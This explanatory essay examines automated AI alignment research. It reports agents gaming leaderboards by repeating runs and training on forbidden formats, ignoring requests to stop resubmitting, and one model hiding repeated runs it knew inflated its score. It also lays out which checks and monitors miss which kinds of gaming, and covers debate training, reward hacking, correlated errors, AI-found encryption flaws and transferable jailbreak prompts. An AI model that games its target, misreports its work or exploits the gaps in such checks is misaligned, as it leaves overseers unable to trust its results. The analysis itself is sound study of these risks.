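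Three runs can't show how often agents behave this way, especially as the team chose them to illustrate particular lessons. They also can't show that the second run succeeded because its score had stopped mattering, since the tasks differed in many other ways. However, the team says its best runs are generally those where agents don't prioritise the score. The third task, unusually, fixed the conclusion in advance, and the team acknowledges that agents may have taken this as a sign that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

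### What each check catches

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Isolated held-out test** | Lucky scores and tricks that work on only one test | Shortcuts that also work on the held-out data |
| **Method description fixed before results** | Explanations invented to fit a result | Repeated runs of the same method |
| **Code review** | Forbidden data, and code that doesn't match its description | Harmless code that an agent runs again and again |
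| **Separate evaluator** | Tampering with the scoring | Information that leaks through the scores |
| **Transcript review** | Repeated runs and choices missing from the final report | A few bad steps in a very long record |
| **Independent rerun** | Results that depended on luck | Shortcuts that work every time |
| **Questions during a run** | An agent that has drifted from the intended goal | False answers, or answers that the question suggested |

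A held-out test catches more gaming the more it differs from the data used in the search. In the April experiments, each task had a second set of test questions, either from other sources or at a harder level. Some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on these questions, so the methods appeared to generalise. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. In the August experiments, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested the model in a new setting, as an agent using tools. The held-out test for power seeking was weaker because it used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

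The August study also prevented several tricks from the April study. In April, agents sent predictions to the server, which let them run the code or use changes in the score to find an answer. In August, they submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator ran it on the questions. The held-out data belonged to another user account, so the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. An agent could still gain by repeating a run, because the evaluator returned scores.

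The short paper each agent wrote about its method was another check. The system stored it before anyone saw a result and published it unchanged afterwards, so the agent couldn't change its reasons to suit the outcome. One AI monitor checked the code for benchmark data and help from stronger models. Another rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the work. Any edit to approved code required a new review. These checks wouldn't stop an agent from running approved code twice, so someone also has to count the attempts.

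Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores, favouring high scores even when the training or validation results were weak. An AI auditor that saw only the papers told flawed work from sound work with 51% accuracy, hardly better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated research.

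Even the best models have trouble finding reward hacking in research logs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark built from 169 transcripts of AI research that contain reward hacking. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the cases in Anthropic's August study, found 55%, and 59% of its flags were correct.

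Those figures don't mean that Anthropic missed nearly half of the cheating, because pointing to the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and Anthropic's monitor read each transcript in parts. The hack in most HackBench transcripts was also artificial. Natural cases were too few and too similar, so the researchers had a language model insert hacks into 128 honest transcripts and adjust the later output to match. Because every transcript contains a hack, the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. Still, even the best monitors miss enough hacks that finding none doesn't prove a run was honest.

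Having someone else repeat a run is a good way to check whether the result was luck, but it won't reveal a shortcut that works every time. An agent that always picks the most common answer will get the same good score on the rerun. Arcadia's repeated runs also ended in the same failures as the originals, so agreement between two runs is weak evidence that either did what the researchers wanted.

The check-ins picked up things that the researchers had missed, and they don't disturb the original agent because they question only a copy. However, asking an agent whether it would act differently without a competition more or less tells it what the questioner suspects. The agent's submissions are better evidence, because ten nearly identical ones in a row look suspicious whatever the agent says about its goals.

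When agents design the test themselves, a good score can also come from a bad test. Li and colleagues had agents build benchmarks meant to be difficult for other models. An agent could make a benchmark look difficult by setting impossible tasks, so the researchers required the agent's own reference solution to score at least 0.9 before any other model attempted the benchmark. AI judges then looked for problems like leaked answers and tasks that no one could complete. In one run, the judges rejected the version that had produced the lowest score so far because it failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to an earlier version and later built a harder benchmark that passed every check.

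### A check that lets too much through

Agents can also raise a safety score by making a model less useful. When Anthropic's jailbreak teams each worked with a single benchmark, a separate check rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, so they would have ranked higher on the leaderboard without the check. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests.

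The check on general capabilities was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals for the original and retrained models did not overlap, so it could miss drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. With 200 questions and a score of 70%, for example, each interval extends about six points either way, and the retrained model could lose around 13 points without being rejected. All ten reported methods therefore passed, even though they lowered the score for following instructions.

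If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The evidence is a little weaker than that because some of the ten methods share an original model and therefore a baseline score. The most likely explanation is still that the methods did some harm and the check was too coarse to detect it. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capabilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

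The leeway in a capability check does more harm in a long search. Agents get no reward for preserving a capability beyond what the check requires, so a method that raises the safety score at the expense of following instructions has an advantage over more careful methods, as long as the loss is small enough to pass. This can happen without any agent intending it, because the leaderboard favors such methods.

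In the two week-long runs with larger models, the winning methods barely met a stricter limit on how often models refused harmless requests, rated from 1 to 10. The winner passed by 0.001 points for the model with 72 billion parameters and scored exactly at the limit for the smaller model. A slightly different sample of conversations might have reversed either result.

Researchers could make the check more sensitive without slowing the search. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would remove much of the noise. Researchers could also keep the short test for the 150 candidates and give only the winner a longer one. A test with four times as many questions would halve the margin of error.

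### What gaming says about an AI's aims

An agent that repeats a run to raise its score is following its instructions in a way its users didn't want. This differs from scheming, which involves a hidden objective. The agents' objective in these studies was the score they had been given, and many said so openly. Arcadia's agents ignored requests to stop resubmitting, but those requests conflicted with the original instruction to get the highest score, which the agents may have treated as more important.

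In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the task explicitly prohibited it. Much of the gaming may therefore come from vague instructions, which developers can improve. But some of Anthropic's agents used benchmark formats in their training data even though the rules forbade it.

The software around a model also affects how much it games its target. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents whose software was repeatedly rewritten, with versions kept or discarded based on a numerical grade. Later versions gamed less on 38 held-out cases in which agents had to write faster code for graphics chips, although they might have been expected to game more because the grade never measured gaming. The study doesn't identify which rewrites reduced the gaming.

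Behaviour also changed within a single run at Arcadia. For example, the restarted agent did real research until it lost first place. Gaming is therefore hard to treat as a fixed trait of a model, and a low rate of gaming in one setting may not carry over to another with a different leaderboard, a noisier judge or a longer deadline.

An AI research system can inflate its results without aiming to. Luo and colleagues tested two systems whose designers had built them to select results by test score. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no evidence that either deliberately picked flattering measures. The reported results could still be too good, because selecting the highest score favors lucky runs, as it does when picking the best of 150 equally good runs.

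In Epoch AI's test of invention, one model didn't report its repeated runs, despite recognising that they would inflate its score. The omission reveals more about the agent than the repetition does, because it shows that a model can recognise a result as misleading and still present it as progress. It doesn't show that the model had any aim beyond a good score, but an agent with only that aim can't be trusted to report its own failures.

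Honest work on a scored task also doesn't prove that an agent has good aims. An agent with a hidden objective might gain nothing by cheating on a leaderboard, and might benefit from behaving well while people are checking. The 1,562 methods that Anthropic's monitor didn't flag are evidence of how agents pursue a score under those particular rules, but much weaker evidence of what the same agents would do in work that nobody can score.

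## Can research by an honest AI still give false assurance?

It can, if the research contains mistakes that people reliably miss. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that automated alignment research could convince a developer that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no AI involved in the research was scheming. People might draw a badly wrong conclusion from the results even if each one is correct.

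### Each generation helps to judge the next

The argument starts from a plan that several researchers have proposed. A developer builds agents that can do empirical alignment research, such as writing code and running experiments, and confirms that they are not scheming. These agents work with people to investigate whether the next generation of AI is safe. If it seems safe, the developer deploys it, and it helps investigate the generation after that. People hand over more of the work each time. These researchers hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older one can still do the research its successor requires.

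Each round ends with a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the new model is to be safe. This overall safety assessment might be a formal report or just one expert's opinion. It needs to be calibrated, so that if a developer gave each of 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them would be scheming. A wrong assessment also affects later models, because a model that passes helps to assess the next one.

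The research could also fail to find a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set that case aside because the developer would know and could stop. They are concerned with a developer that has failed but believes it has succeeded.

AI companies already do parts of this. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, and Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's April study as an early stage of automation. At this stage, people choose the targets and combine the evidence, but agents make many smaller judgements. An agent that searches for faults decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the transcript. Later, agents might invent their own measures of alignment and write the assessments, while people review the work much as a funding body does. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research that used it.

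### Tasks that people judge badly

Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a very capable model directly, since that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers must rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with implanted faults, and signs of deception in a model's activations. Someone must then decide how well those results predict the model's behaviour in real use.

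Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one with no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a bus in a photograph, though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes something look like a bus. Judging what today's honesty tests imply about a much more capable model is harder, because experts disagree and most of them could be wrong in the same direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds.

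Combining the evidence is also hard to supervise, because many results depend on the same methods and assumptions. Deciding which lines of research deserve more resources is hard to supervise too. If developers train an agent on human approval of such work, it will learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement. Reviewers will then tend to overlook the same mistakes in its research.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

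A simple calculation shows how much damage one shared assumption can do. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone studies it. Ten papers then each report a good result. A safe model is certain to produce a good result, and a scheming model does so one time in three. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only about once in 59,000 times, and the chance that this model is scheming falls to

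(1/3)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/3)¹⁰) ≈ 0.0017%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, even a scheming model produces good results every time. A scheming model would then pass all ten with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

and the chance that this model is scheming is about 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%. That is more than 5,000 times as high, although nobody has misreported a result.

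| Papers with good results | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with a shared assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

After the first few papers, more research of the same kind barely lowers the risk. Testing the assumption they share would lower it far more. If an experiment reduced the chance that this assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. It would fall further, to about 0.01%, if each of the ten papers instead relied on a separate assumption with a 10% chance of being false.

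Researchers may not know what their papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory of how agents behave. A shared interpretability technique is easy to spot, but a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

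Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They used models based on years of rising house prices to price bundles of mortgages, and many loans that had seemed to carry separate risks defaulted together.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human research has the same problems, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI research may be worse. One is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, and reviewers would catch eight of them. If training removes those eight, the research improves, but the reviewers will find nothing wrong and have no warning of the two errors that remain.

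Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and leave it where the model under test can read it, which would reveal the test. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could also leak in ways no reviewer would check.

Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them carefully, and a larger body of work has more hidden connections. Some of that work may be too difficult for human reviewers to evaluate. A method for aligning a superintelligent model might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns an AI has learned from more data than a person could examine.

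The remaining reason is that agents resemble one another. They may share the same weights, training data and reward model, so a hundred agents can all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors, and that the correlation is stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Stronger AI reviewers may therefore be less independent of one another.

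Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements. They used 15 open models and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same one at a rate of

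*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two AI reviewers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family. With that correlation, both reviewers would accept 4.2% of false claims. The average for models from different families was 0.26, and both would then accept 3.3%. Choosing better reviewers would help more than choosing reviewers from different families. If two models from the same family each accepted only 5% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim about 2% of the time.

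In the actual data, using different model families made almost no difference. With one way of reading the activations, both members of a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Larger panels may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of AI judge also make mistakes in the same places.

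Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger" must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both sentences, they share an error. If both accept only the false sentence, each is consistent, so checking for contradictions does not reveal the error. Better training can make this second case more common, because a model that has learned to be consistent rarely contradicts itself when it is wrong.

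These experiments use simple statements and grading tasks, which are much easier than judging alignment research. They also don't show that AI models share more errors than human researchers do. People read the same papers, learn the same methods and follow the same fashions, which can lead them to share errors, as physicists did when they believed in the aether.

### Why trial and error may come too late

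Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose the mistakes. This works better in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on later experiments in this way, because a mistake may not be exposed until a misaligned model is deployed.

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but the patients may die. Testing it in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. When developers train an AI to make money, they can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. They might begin with a virtual trading account, then move to a real one, and finally let the AI run a company. The later tests are riskier, but a company can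 recover from most bad results. Research into making AI more capable is similar, since a bad idea eventually shows up as a benchmark score that doesn't improve.

The direct test of whether a superintelligent model is aligned is to deploy it and see whether there is a catastrophe. Safe tests, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may be misleading. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If they can't, capabilities research could get ahead of alignment research even if alignment is solvable.

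Such tests exist for current models. Developers often learn from misbehaviour before it does serious harm, partly because it tends to be visible in today's models, for instance when their intentions appear in their written reasoning. If later models also fail in small and visible ways first, trial and error will keep working for longer. The argument holds only if a model passes its assessment and then does something people cannot undo.

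### Which premises have evidence?

| Premise | Evidence so far | Still a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Each generation helps to judge the next** | Agents already test and retrain new models | Agents will write the overall assessments |
| **Nobody can measure alignment directly** | A direct test of a very capable model would be dangerous | No good test in between will turn up |
| **People judge the important tasks badly** | Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, and whole fields have been wrong before | Such mistakes will be large enough to make an assessment badly wrong |
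| **Errors survive review** | Agents make many errors, including ones they conceal | Reviewers will miss the serious ones |
| **AI errors are harder to catch than human ones** | AI models share many errors | Human researchers would share fewer |
| **Trial and error comes too late** | None from very capable models | The first serious failure will be irreversible |

Evidence about whether errors survive review is hard to collect because researchers can't count errors they haven't found. Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. Human experts also rejected the papers agents wrote in the open-ended research tests. People noticed the problem in all these cases, so the cases are evidence that agents make errors but not that the errors go undetected. Bowkis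 and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

Developers could also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. A developer who knows that many AI-written papers contain hidden mistakes might give a thousand of them the same weight as ten good human-written papers. It would lose most of the benefit of automation but would be much less likely to deploy a dangerous model by mistake. This would work only if developers discounted the research enough, and a company eager to release a model has a reason to discount it too little.

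### Learning from easier tasks

If human approval is an unreliable guide to good research, developers need another way to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. They could train an agent on a related task that people can judge and hope that its skill generalises. For example, developers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since both tasks require understanding why a model behaves as it does.

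But this training can only be as good as the honesty tests. If those tests measure how honest a model appears, the agent may become very good at predicting appearances. Developers also can't check whether the skill has transferred unless they can judge the experiments the agent designs, which was the original difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could get better at judging the hard task itself.

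Some people expect that training models on more and more checkable tasks will give them good judgement everywhere. Models have become good at writing, which has no clear criteria, but this is weak evidence that they will learn to do tasks whose results people are bad at judging. People can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models for it directly.

Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation in steps. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an agent on the first level and test it on the second. Good results would be some evidence that the agent can also handle the third. This works best when people's judgement is reliable at both lower levels. If people are easily persuaded by certain bad arguments, an agent that has learned to make those arguments will pass at both levels and then fail at the third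 without anyone noticing.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

The alternative is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In debate, for example, the judge may only need to examine the step the two AIs disagree on.

Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions helps if they are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, experts could easily disagree about how much an experiment with a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next generation of agents. The answers also have to be combined, which is simple in a deductive argument because a single false step defeats it. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, so a judge who gets each one right can still reach the wrong conclusion by misjudging how they depend on each other.

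In debate, a dishonest debater can also make a long argument with a flaw that is too hard to find. Suppose the argument has a thousand steps and one is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack, and if it chooses at random, the judge will nearly always find that step to be sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle to earlier work on debate. A newer form, prover-estimator debate, avoids it for problems that divide into parts stably enough, which roughly means that small errors about the parts do not overturn the answer to the whole. It isn't clear that safety assessments are stable in this sense, particularly when much of the evidence depends on a single assumption.

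In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. More recent work has trained models to debate, with better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy declined after reaching 72.6%. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

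The critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably lead to this kind of gaming unless something restrains the players. Such a limit would seriously handicap the critic in a debate about a safety assessment, where it might have to explain how dozens of papers depend on one another. The researchers could also check whether accuracy was really improving, because the mathematics problems had known answers, which they kept out of the debate training. They would have no such check for most alignment research.

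Using debate to argue that a model is safe requires still more assumptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists three, which concern obfuscated arguments, whether training converges, and whether the models explore enough during training.

### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of research that people have to check. An agent would periodically write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions would give the new papers a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

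Human reviewers could then read a handful of papers closely, and would be less likely to count the same evidence ten times. This seems more promising than having an agent select the most important existing papers, because people would have to trust its selection. But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If all the original papers made the same false assumption, a perfect summary would lead to the same false conclusion. Condensing ten such papers into one would not change the 9% chance of scheming unless the assumption became easier to notice and somebody tested it.

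Safety engineers can deal with connected evidence more directly by drawing up a network that records which claims depend on which others and calculating the overall probability from it. This would give the right answer in the ten-paper example, provided someone knew to include the shared assumption.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that people have "a real shot" at doing so. He aims for AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts, which would be much easier to supervise than a superintelligence. People could keep reviewing its work and intervene when they saw a problem, rather than hand everything over to it.

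Carlsmith is most optimistic about empirical research. Scientists have a good record of evaluating experiments, because they can test predictions and collect more data. Philosophy and speculation about the future have a worse record, and parts of alignment research resemble them. But automated empirical research could help with those parts too. Many agents could test methods such as debate, study how training generalises and look for better ways to detect deception before people had to rely on AI for the hardest judgements.

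He also points out that people can evaluate how research was produced as well as the research itself. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still find out who wrote it and who reviewed it. If researchers could establish that an agent was sincerely trying to do good work, they would have more reason to believe results they couldn't fully check. This is a weaker answer to Bowkis and colleagues, because the agents they describe may be sincere and still wrong. Researchers would also need evidence that the agent's judgement was good, including on questions where people's judgement is flawed.

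Carlsmith's optimism depends on three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough, including the parts they cannot test by experiment or formal proof. They must either prevent scheming or find a way to get good research from models that may be withholding or sabotaging it. They also need enough time, data, staff and compute. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on, and even a very good automated researcher would be little use to a company that gave it only a week before the next release. Carlsmith has no clever solution to the shortage of resources. He thinks developers must put in the work, and that slowing the growth of AI capabilities is extremely important because it would give them time.

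Carlsmith shares many of the worries that Bowkis and colleagues raise. He accepts that a company may not get a second chance if a mistake leads it to trust a dangerous model. His case depends on whether empirical research can improve people's judgement soon enough, and there is little evidence about that yet. Debate training has improved in the past year, but only on problems with known answers.

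Anthropic's August study offers a narrower reason for optimism. In it, Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that well-measured alignment failures are "comparatively safe to automate" because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, measures whether a fix works. This is a good reply for the task of reducing a known failure, especially as the gains carried over to held-out benchmarks.

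Calling the benchmarks "objective" is a little too strong. Some apply fixed rules, but in others a language model grades the answers, and it may share errors with the agents whose work it is grading. The benchmarks also can't show whether the list of failures is complete, or how far results from small models apply to large ones. These questions matter when a developer uses the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. Even ten improved scores would all depend on the same assumption, that the model will behave in real use as it does in testing, so they aren't fully independent reasons for confidence.

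## How can people misuse these tools?

People can do harm with these tools even when the tools work as intended. A tool that finds weaknesses helps anyone who wants to exploit them, and automated researchers built for safety work can also make AI more capable. Automating research also lets people publish careless or slanted papers faster than anyone can check them.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model and published in July. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Neither attack affects systems in use.

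The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is very easy to check. It takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A formal proof can help confirm it, but experts often still have to check the statement being proved.

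Breaking the HAWK signature scheme was the kind of problem that Steinhardt recommends for oversight tools, one that is hard to solve but easy to check. Such problems also suit attackers, because someone who may have found a way to forge signatures can check it by trying it.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported more serious findings in a joint statement on December 5. They said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws were there from the start, because they come from the mathematics itself. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer encryption that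 the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

US agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier in two notices. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Both could be true, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once an attack becomes affordable.

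Accounts also differ on whether the government asked companies to pause the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. He adds that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed reports of a pause request and says it isn't slowing AI. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

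### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The company's software normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

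The researchers made none of these molecules, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still need a laboratory, the right materials and considerable skill. An attack on encryption needs no laboratory, because a computer can both find and test it. More compute therefore helps a digital attacker more directly than a chemical one, at least while laboratory work remains difficult.

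Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers offer such models through a controlled online service and share code and data only on request. Developers can then record who uses a model and refuse some requests, though someone with enough expertise could still build a similar model from public data.

### Who should know about a weakness?

Anthropic published its July attacks in detail and withheld the December ones. The difference makes sense, because HAWK was still only a candidate standard. Its designers lost a proposal when it was broken, but the attack did no harm to the public. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is moving to new encryption and people will trust the new methods more if they survive AI attacks. He adds that this holds only if AI doesn't break all the hard problems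 that encryption relies on.

The companies have not named any algorithm affected by the December findings, so organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. Owners of bitcoin, for example, don't know whether the mathematics behind their digital signatures is affected. But this secrecy does fairly little harm if one repair works for every weakness, and here the advice to everyone is to move to the post-quantum standards. It would do more harm if each weakness needed its own repair.

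Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement.

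The December findings support her on one point. The research led to the warning, and both companies then moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Without the research, they would probably still be following the old timetable.

The argument for pausing the research is that it would leave no new discoveries to steal. If American companies are several years ahead, a pause could give everyone time to change their encryption before a hostile government finds the same weaknesses. If they are only six months ahead, a pause would gain little and might leave defenders unaware of what their opponents know. The size of the lead isn't public. Continuing the research while tightly restricting the results looks like the better choice, but it depends on the companies' security, which VandeHei notes they manage themselves.

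Better tools can eventually favour defenders. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses, and a defender and an attacker each find any given one 90% of the time. If their searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one weakness the defender missed is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 85%

If the attacker and defender both improve until they find each weakness 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. This assumes the defender searches first and repairs everything it finds before the attacker strikes. Replacing the encryption used across the internet takes years, so for now repairing weaknesses is a bigger problem than finding them.

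Staged disclosure is meant to give defenders time to repair a fault before it becomes public. The finder tells whoever can repair it, waits, and then publishes. For ordinary software, a common deadline is 90 days. This also works for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can retrain or replace it. It works poorly for a model with public weights, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

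Prompts that Transluce's investigator agents developed against a small Llama model also got past the safeguards of a much larger one, so publishing a full set of working prompts would help people misuse both models. Keeping the method secret would protect less than withholding the prompts, because even an investigator with one billion parameters learned to defeat a larger model's safeguards, and other people could train a similar one.

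Transluce's founders want outsiders to be able to inspect such tools because companies have a commercial interest in how their own products are judged. That is a strong argument for letting outsiders see a tool's code, its error rates and the faults it found, but a much weaker one for letting them see the most dangerous prompts, which a few trusted testers could check instead.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

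The agents in Anthropic's alignment studies searched the literature, wrote training code and learned from failed experiments. Research to make models more capable needs the same skills, so a company can often redirect an agent just by giving it a different benchmark. This is why Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate empirical research for their own purposes. Some safety methods also improve capability directly. In the April study, for example, the agents made a strong model better at its task, and a company with no interest in safety would still want that improvement.

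Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research there. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this.

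| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That figure covers every kind of AI help, so it doesn't show how much tools from safety research contributed.

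In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, better methods must supply all the extra progress. When they supplied a share *s* of progress before, they must now arrive faster by a factor of

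1 + 1/*s*

The rate of finding better methods rises 3 times if methods supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Because the overall speed-up is also uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes the two matter equally, so doubling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she estimates that about ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

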